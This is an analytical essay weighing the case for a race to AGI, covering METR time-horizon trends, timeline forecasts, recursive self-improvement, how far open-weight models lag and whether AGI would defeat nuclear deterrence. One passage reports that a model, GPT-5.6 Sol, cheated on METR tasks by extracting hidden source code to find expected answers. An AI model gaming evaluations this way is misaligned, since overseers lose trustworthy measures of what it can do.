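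In January, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days among models released since 2024. METR later corrected an error in these estimates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of October, puts its horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times GPT-5's. Horowitz and Kahn may have been right that GPT-5 was a normal advance, but when horizons are growing this fast, a normal advance is not evidence of a plateau.

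The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 61 hours.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating included extracting hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

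METR's time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that extend METR's trend line. It doesn't support the claim that progress has stalled, though, because the gains of the past two years came in the harder range above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025.

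### Reliability and judgment

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work, so the 80% horizon is a better guide to how much work to hand over without checking it. METR reads this horizon off the same curve, and Metavert gives it as about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, had horizons of 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 2.4, and the 80% horizon by only about 1.4. This difference may be noise, because the confidence intervals overlap and METR says the two trends have been very similar over the long run.

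Even 80% reliability is poor for a long job. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step job correctly about 11% of the time, unless somebody catches its mistakes. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about 20 seconds. That estimate isn't reliable, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure 99% reliability, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that must not fail. Kannegieter's point about compounding errors still holds. Users also have a new reason to distrust results they haven't checked, because some models cheat on tests.

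METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. Each has clear instructions, and a computer can score it. None requires knowledge of the project's history, and METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. The tasks therefore provide little evidence about two of the weaknesses Horowitz and Kahn list, long-term memory and learning on the job.

In November METR tried to fix some of this with a broader set of tests, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people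 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kannegieter anticipated this weakness. He noted that a program can learn Go by playing because every game has a winner, but that most real tasks have no such signal. That objection has held up better than anything he wrote about arithmetic or puzzles.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest current case for the skeptics. He argues that data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI show far shorter time horizons than the benchmarks do. At 80% success, he says, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is better evidence than a list of silly mistakes made by AI, because it concerns real research work at a company with strong reasons to automate it. But it covers only a few months, and Naam says Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

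### Why the forecasts differ by twenty years

Forecasters have reacted to this evidence very differently. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives that year, changed its forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). It did so after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for that estimate, so outsiders can't check it.

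The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The dates below come from the July 2026 question list on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
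|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have only the world's best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including a Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder set, which includes assembling a model car with a robot | October 2032 |
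| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

The panel in the last row was more skeptical than its median year of 2050 suggests. That year assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

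The definitions explain part of the spread. The AI Futures Project asks about a single occupation, AI research, in which models are already strong. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the one that is hardest to automate. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon in the hardest occupation is a thousandth of the horizon in AI research, and both grow at the same rate. The hardest occupation would then trail by about ten doublings, which is a little over three years at four months per doubling, or about six years at the older rate of seven months. So the stricter definition might move the date from 2027 to the early 2030s, but not to 2050. The rest of the gap is a real disagreement, probably in large part about whether progress on checkable tasks will carry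 over to other tasks.

Neither group has a very good forecasting record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

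The AI Futures Project's dates also depend a lot on judgment. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would lay off its software engineers to keep, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If a year means about 2,000 working hours, reaching it from 70 minutes takes almost eleven doublings. At four months each, Kokotajlo's own estimate of the current rate, that puts the Automated Coder in late 2029. An earlier date requires the doublings to speed up, as they might if AI automates more of AI research. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether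 any finite one would be enough.

Others who take short timelines seriously are less sure of 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, though he thinks treating the chance of superintelligence in 2027 as negligible would be a clear mistake.

Horowitz and Kahn are right that without an agreed definition of AGI, the race has no finish line. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck, 2025) reports that participants at an October 2025 conference made the same complaint and added that nobody had explained what victory would mean. But Aschenbrenner's argument needs only AI that can do AI research, so the first row of the table is the relevant one for him. The Commission's standard, AI that beats the best people at every task, is harder to meet than anything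 in the table. So either a crash program must make sense for a goal that may be decades away, or the Commission's proposal needs a less demanding goal.

### What an uncertain date means for a crash program

A crash program sacrifices other goals for speed, so whether it is worthwhile depends on when AGI arrives. Under the Commission's DX rating, other buyers of chips and transformers would have to wait. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the lead is worth having, a two-year wait is a small sacrifice. If AGI arrives in 2047, the government would either keep those buyers waiting for decades or drop the priority long before AGI arrived. Kannegieter has a more serious worry, that leaders who think they have three years left could justify almost anything, including nationalizing the labs and shutting out foreign researchers.

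Very short timelines are also a problem for the program's supporters. If AI can automate AI research by the end of 2027, a project that Congress first funds that year would have little time to build anything and would mostly have to secure or take over what private companies already own.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a good reason not to commit trillions of dollars to a deadline, but it doesn't justify assuming that no emergency will come. An official who dismissed AGI in 2024 because models failed ARC, or in 2025 because GPT-5 was a disappointment, would have had to reconsider within two years. Zvi seems right that a plan is bad if it assumes AGI won't arrive by 2027, or if it has no fallback in case AGI takes longer. Some preparations, such as protecting model weights from theft and the investment in electricity and research that Horowitz and Kahn already support, pass this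 test because they are useful whether AGI is one year away or twenty.

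## Would the first country to reach AGI stay ahead?

With most technologies, a country that gets there four months before its rival gains little more than a four-month lead. The argument for racing to AGI depends on the lead growing, which its supporters expect to happen through recursive self-improvement.

### How a lead could grow

Suppose two countries are developing AI, capability doubles every four months, and the leader is four months ahead, so its systems are twice as capable as the follower's. The leader then automates its research and starts to work ten times as fast. The follower needs four more months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes forty months of progress at the old rate, which is ten doublings. The leader's systems are then about a thousand times as capable as the follower's by the same measure.

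A lead can stay the same length in months and still become much larger. The follower is still only four months behind. If it now automates too and works ten times as fast, it will reach the leader's present level in four months, but by then the leader will have advanced another ten doublings.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

- If the follower steals the leader's system on the day the leader starts using it, and has the chips to run it, both countries work ten times as fast. The leader stays one doubling ahead, and a doubling now takes about 12 days.
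- If a shortage of chips for experiments means the leader can only work twice as fast, its four months hold eight months of progress, or two doublings.
- If the easy improvements run out after three doublings and the leader stalls, the follower makes the same three doublings within about five weeks of automating, and the lead is gone.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. Better algorithms produce better AI, which helps to find more algorithms, but new ideas also get harder to find. If making algorithms 1% more efficient causes further improvements to arrive more than 1% faster, progress accelerates by itself. If the speedup is less than 1%, progress slows down unless somebody adds researchers or chips.

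This threshold also determines whether a head start lasts. In a model of this kind, if two countries have the same chips and staff but one has better algorithms, its relative lead shrinks below the threshold, stays constant at the threshold, and grows above it. Below the threshold, the country with more chips and researchers eventually gets ahead, whoever started first. So the second premise of the race argument is roughly a claim that AI research will soon be above the threshold, at least for long enough to matter.

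### What might hold the leader back

AI researchers need a lot of chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula for combining labor with computing power to estimate what would happen if the supply of brilliant AI researchers were unlimited but the number of chips stayed the same. With one plausible setting, software progress would become at most about 30 times faster. That limit is three times as high as the speed-up in the example above.

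The ceiling depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing chips, which the formula represents with a parameter called ρ (rho). Forethought's figure uses a ρ of −0.2. If labor and computing power have equal weight in the formula, a ρ of −1 would lower the ceiling from about 30 to 2. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well labor can replace experimental computing power, and report that it was inconclusive. It is therefore unclear whether this bottleneck would prevent a large lead.

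A tight bottleneck wouldn't make the two countries equal, either. At the ceiling, the lead would come from chips and no longer from algorithms, because research speed in this formula is then proportional to computing power. A country with twice as many chips would do research twice as fast.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, raises a different doubt in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one would, and that some steps in research have to wait for others. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Better tools can let more researchers work usefully at once, but developing those tools also takes research. If the tools improve too slowly, automation might make progress permanently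 faster without making it accelerate.

That would rule out an intelligence explosion, but the leader could still gain a large lead. In the example, it does so by researching at ten times the normal speed for four months, with no further acceleration after the initial jump.

The leading country's advantage might also be larger on some tasks than on others. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely on tasks where a computer can check the answer than across the whole economy. So a country could get far ahead at coding, mathematics and making AI more efficient while staying only slightly ahead at most of the things it wanted AI for.

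### How much AI research does AI do?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how close the industry is to the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that growth in research effort produces equal growth in the efficiency of algorithms, because both have roughly tripled each year. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make research about 15% more productive (one divided by 6.5). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

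The real gain per point appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published this April, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point.

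However, that is an average, and recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% in total, the last eight would have had to add about 15% each to reach fourfold, which is right at the threshold. The authors say they have almost no direct evidence on this number. Two of them wrote in a July note for METR that the evidence for bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

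The AI companies' own figures for AI's role in their research are rising quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic test of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with half the time for Claude models from 2025.

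OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. The median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August, according to a chart from OpenAI's report that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced.

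These numbers show that researchers find AI useful, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive. A company can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. The most relevant figure is still METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the example, that speedup would put the leader two doublings ahead instead of one.

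AI has done less well at a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a leader in AI research would also have found the easy improvements already.

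*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest advances. If that continues, automation will speed up progress briefly before it stalls, and the follower will be able to catch up as it does in the five-week case.

In August 2025, forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely but possible. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. They made these forecasts before most of the evidence above existed.

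### Arbel and Tokson: no finish line

Law professors Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama and Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that the leading country could not hold on to its lead, even if that lead grew. They say the space race had an end because one country could plant a flag on the Moon, whereas AI competition can go on forever. They argue that a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. If officials mean this by winning, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so in public.

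They then describe how AI knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly, and Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's methods. Companies hire one another's researchers. Some developers also train models on the outputs of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Spies would find AI models easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because the models are in networked data centers that private companies own.

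Arbel and Tokson's best example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when the leader speeds up, it often speeds up its followers too.

They also expect market leads to be short. Users switch easily between models, and a model doesn't become much more useful to each customer as others join, so being first doesn't lock in a monopoly. They admit that both sides of this question have strong arguments.

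They also admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to the factories, capital and hands-on knowledge required, and say AI is different because it spreads through papers, software interfaces and people. But they expect hardware and electricity to be the ultimate limits on self-improving AI. If they are right, a lead in AI would depend on the same kind of assets that protected the lead in lithography, and copied algorithms would be of limited use to a country without the chips to run them.

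They respond only briefly to the argument that recursive self-improvement would keep the first country ahead. They say a durable lead would require exponential growth, that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that under scaling laws, equal improvements require ever-larger increases in computing power. They conclude that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. They are roughly right that a durable lead requires exponential growth, since a head start does fade when growth is slower. But scaling laws describe what more computing power achieves with a given method, and the dispute is mostly about how fast AI can find better methods.

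The four-month gap between o1 and R1 is also weaker evidence than it seems that a lead would stay small. Four months is a short lag when people do the research, but in the example the leader gains ten doublings in that time. Leaks keep a lead small only if secrets spread faster than the leader makes new discoveries. DeepSeek also knew what to aim for because OpenAI had released o1, and a leader that kept its best research system to itself would give competitors much less to copy.

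A rival could catch up faster by stealing model weights, and Arbel and Tokson agree with Aschenbrenner that American labs are easy to steal from. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government should tighten the labs' security, while Arbel and Tokson conclude that the lead isn't worth racing for.

Their greatest concern is safety. They think a race rewards shortcuts, encourages people to hand too many decisions to AI, and could provoke the conflict it is meant to win. They still think an American lead is worth having, as in any competitive industry, but not at the expense of ordinary cost-benefit regulation. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but say it would be extraordinarily reckless to deploy it before anyone knows how to align it with human goals. So their case against a lasting lead is strongest for AI that falls short of superintelligence, whereas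 Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly about superintelligence itself.

Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis, makes a narrower objection that avoids this problem. The objection is that a government can't count on recursive self-improvement to produce a decisive lead in time to justify the investment, because nobody knows what the process requires or where it stops.

### How far behind are the followers?

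The best recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the two gaps aren't the same. Epoch AI compares scores on its capabilities index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

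| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AISI, 2025 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 months |
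| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks on a network | Almost 7 months |

Epoch's scores also allow a rough comparison between the countries. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so Kimi was about five to eight months behind. But Kimi's confidence interval, from 148 to 159, includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says the American lead has shrunk to two or three months, but gives no source.

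These figures cover only released models. The leader may have a better one in private, and developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, so the true gap may be larger. But AISI says it probably slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do, because it didn't try hard to get the best out of them. Those models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

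AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence suggests that they have not yet done so. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, on developing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, which could teach it to do common tasks well without giving it the skills needed for the hardest ones.

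An eight-point lead might help the leader's research a lot. If each additional point made researchers 9% more productive, which is probably too generous, the lead would make them about twice as productive. But followers can often use the leader's released models for their own research, which reduces that advantage. And people still did most of the research behind the models in the table, so these gaps are weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most of it.

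### What would settle the question?

If the race argument is right, each new model should raise research productivity by more than the last, and the gain should pass 15% per ECI point. An AI company could measure this by randomly giving some of its teams a new model while the others keep the old one. The gap between the leader and its followers should also grow in ECI points, even if it stays at about four months. An increase from seven points to eight fits the argument but is far too small to prove anything.

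If the critics are right, followers should keep matching the leader's models within months, including models that AI mostly built, and the gap should stay near eight points. The next test is how long open-weight models take to match what Mythos Preview could do in April 2026. If they take much longer than the usual four to seven months, the argument from leaks will look weaker. The critics' case would look stronger if spending on AI agents surged without making models improve any faster.

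To help answer the bottleneck question, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. If small groups reached that point, a leader would gain little from running millions of copies.

Better data may still not answer the question in time to be useful. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and recommends that companies disclose more about how far they have automated their research. A secret government project would make that disclosure less likely, so the public might know less about whether a lead was growing when that information mattered most.

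## Would AGI give one country military dominance?

Even if the first country to build AGI gets far ahead, the argument for racing also depends on that lead bringing military dominance. China, the main rival, has nuclear weapons that could prevent this, but Aschenbrenner thinks drone swarms could destroy them. A commentary published by LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, is uncertain whether he is right. If he is, it predicts that the leader would become the only nuclear power, able to demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

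In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts say AGI could give a state: weapons that nobody can defend against, a shield that stops even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate other countries' politics. The critics have written most, and most convincingly, about the weapons and the shield.

### Fearon on the nuclear revolution

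James Fearon's paper in the same collection, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on AI staying near the human level.

Fearon starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In earlier wars, a state whose army had collapsed could threaten very little, but a nuclear state that is losing can still destroy the winner's cities as long as some of its weapons survive. The ability to retaliate after an enemy's first strike is called a secure second strike. If an invader can't take that ability away, it risks losing its own cities to gain some territory, which no sensible government would do. Better drones or tanks don't change this, even if a superintelligence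 designs them.

North Korea is his main example. It has less than half South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, and the United States has thousands more warheads. Yet nobody can safely invade it, and American pressure has not stopped its nuclear program. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment added on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power. It is hard to see why North Korea would give in if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

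North Korea is good evidence that a huge advantage in wealth and arms may not be enough to coerce a determined state, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are the reason. It didn't test a nuclear weapon until 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the half-century before that. During that time it had China as an ally and could bombard Seoul with conventional weapons.

In Fearon's account, countries with nuclear weapons can still come into conflict, but the weapons turn that conflict from a wrestling match into an auction. The stronger side can win a wrestling match even if the weaker side cares more about the result. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. AGI would make a country stronger, but strength counts for less in a nuclear crisis.

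A contest over who will accept more risk of nuclear war doesn't always favor the defender, though. If China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, and AGI gave China stronger conventional forces, the United States would have to choose between losing the island and raising the risk of nuclear war.

### Limits on any intelligence

Fearon says AGI would undo the nuclear revolution only if it made possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defense. He complains that the debate about this resembles Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI hacks an enemy's nuclear command system, the enemy can physically disconnect it from outside networks. He admits he has no answer if AGI then brainwashes the people who run the system, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems by then.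 If AGI builds a perfect missile shield, the enemy can smuggle in small bombs the way traffickers smuggle drugs, and Fearon says it "would really be something" if AGI caught all the smugglers.

He has a serious point about policy. If AGI could do anything that physics allows, nobody could safely trust any government with it, including their own. Destroying AI research everywhere would then make more sense than racing. So the case for racing requires AGI to be powerful enough to defeat China's nuclear forces, but not so powerful that its American owners become a danger to Americans. Such a level of power may exist, but supporters of the race should have to say where it is.

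Fearon then suggests some limits that would apply to any intelligence:

- AGI can't break the laws of physics, so it won't travel faster than light.
- AGI can't predict random choices. If a general flips coins in private to decide where to attack, AGI can't know the answer before the order goes out.
- AGI can't collect enough information to predict complicated events. Fearon doubts it could say whether the United States and China will fight in 2028, just as it couldn't name next week's lottery numbers.
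- AGI can't make large groups of people coordinate easily. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to get through factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Fearon cites Arrow's theorem, a proof that no method of combining individual preferences into a group choice can meet a few modest conditions all at once.

Most of these limits protect a nuclear arsenal less than they seem to. No law of physics stops a sensor from finding a submarine. A submarine can hide its next turn by choosing it at random, but that doesn't help if a drone is already following it. An attacker only needs to know where the enemy's weapons will be for the next half hour, not predict a war years ahead. Arrow's theorem is about combining many people's preferences, so it has little bearing on armies, which mostly follow orders. The practical problem of turning an idea into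 a working force matters more, because it gives the other side time to respond.

### The odds of a perfect strike

Fearon's point about complexity is much stronger when he applies it to a disarming strike. The attacker has to destroy submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same time. That takes thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doesn't give numbers, but some hypothetical ones illustrate the difficulty:

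- If a strike has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, all of them will work about 37% of the time.
- If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives.
- To have a 99% chance that all 1,000 steps work, the attacker needs each step to work 99.999% of the time.

Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could be a catastrophe.

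These calculations assume that each step succeeds or fails independently, but failures often share a cause. Suppose one tracking method covers all ten submarines and either works for all of them or fails for all of them. If it works 99% of the time, the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying all ten, up from 90% in the example, and a 1% chance of missing every one. The calculations also leave out backups. If each of the 1,000 steps had an independent backup that was just as reliable, the chance of complete success would rise from 37% to 99.9%. But a second missile isn't an independent backup if it is aimed at the same decoy as the first. If there is a 5% chance that the enemy has fooled the whole tracking system, no number of extra missiles will raise the chance of success above 95%.

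Fearon's other point, that nobody could know what the probabilities are, is therefore a bigger obstacle than multiplying them. A planner would need about 3,000 tries in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in a thousand tries. Some steps can be tested in peacetime, such as following enemy submarines, which Winter-Levy says the American navy did fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s. But no country can test whether it could destroy all the submarines at once, along with everything else, while the enemy is trying to deceive it.

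An AGI might estimate the odds better than any general, but a president would still have to risk the country's cities on that estimate. Lalwani doubts a president would take that risk, even if an AI reported with certainty where all of China's weapons were.

### Finding the weapons

AI seems best suited to finding targets. The United States probably already collects more data on mobile launchers than its analysts can examine, and Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. Submarines are harder to find because radar doesn't work through seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater. AI might still detect them through sensor fusion, combining sonar with magnetic disturbances from their steel hulls and radar images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface.

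Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that sensor fusion (combining data from many sensors) can't provide the certainty a disarming strike needs. According to Lin's (2025) review, which has the same title, Geist reasons that some of the data will be false because sensors fail and enemies lie. Analysts therefore need a theory about which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality won't supply one.

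Geist also draws on computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it gets larger. Suppose satellites detect 40 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. That allows about a trillion combinations, and each additional vehicle doubles the number. If the readings on one vehicle affect how to interpret the others, a computer can't judge each vehicle separately. In the worst case, as the number of vehicles grows, the work soon becomes too much for any computer.

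Lin admires the book but points out that this result only covers the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and computers can often find a nearly correct answer quickly. That is a serious weakness in Geist's argument, since the attacker chooses when to strike and can wait until the problem is easier to solve. But a nearly correct answer might miss a submarine, and the defender can use decoys to make the problem harder.

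Geist thinks AI will help the defender do this. Karadeniz (2025), in another review of the book, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. The defender also knows its own forces, so it can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess which tricks to prepare for. Many of these tricks are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest covering roads with netting, building fake launchers, playing submarine recordings underwater and driving the real launchers faster. A country that has lost the race to AGI could do all of this.

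Past predictions of perfect surveillance have been too optimistic. In 1996 the head of the U.S. Air Force said that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Yet in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack Russian airfields. Fearon takes the raid as evidence that an enemy could smuggle nuclear weapons past a missile shield. But the raid is also some evidence against him, because cheap drones destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. This was a small version of the attack on a nuclear arsenal that Aschenbrenner predicted, though it didn't touch Russia's submarines.

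### Genius and speed on the battlefield

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) examines what AGI would do for an army in most wars, where neither side tries to destroy a nuclear arsenal. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AGI could make better and faster decisions, but that both advantages have limits.

An AGI might find the best strategy available, but that strategy would still be a gamble, because a good opponent avoids being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player loses a third of the rounds to someone who chooses at random. Weisiger's military example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on tricking the Allies into sending forces to the Low Countries while the main attack came through the Ardennes. If the French and British had realized this sooner, they could have cut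 off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger also expects early military AGI to have blind spots that enemies could exploit.

An AGI-run army's speed would have limits because enemies adapt and weapons run out. When drones became important in Ukraine, both sides began using jammers and nets against them. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's first target, so an AGI-run army would constantly need new equipment and could fight only as fast as its suppliers could replace what it lost.

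Even a decisive victory might not achieve its purpose. The United States had more than enough military power in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it couldn't establish the government it wanted in either country. Weisiger thinks propaganda written by AGI could make occupation harder, because people who suspect a machine wrote it may become more determined to resist.

These are good reasons to doubt that AGI would make its owner unbeatable, but the 1940 example also shows how much a successful gamble can achieve, since Germany defeated a major power in six weeks. Weisiger agrees that AGI would bring real advantages, and says that without AGI, an advanced military would be at less of a disadvantage than a backward one.

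Fearon guesses that AGI will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire. But he accepts that if China got AGI-enhanced targeting first, it could find it easier to knock out American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Taking Taiwan would fall far short of world domination, but a war over the island is the one American planners worry about most. A modest lead in AGI would matter a great deal if it decided that war, even if nuclear deterrence still protected both homelands.

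### What if AI makes the weapons cheap?

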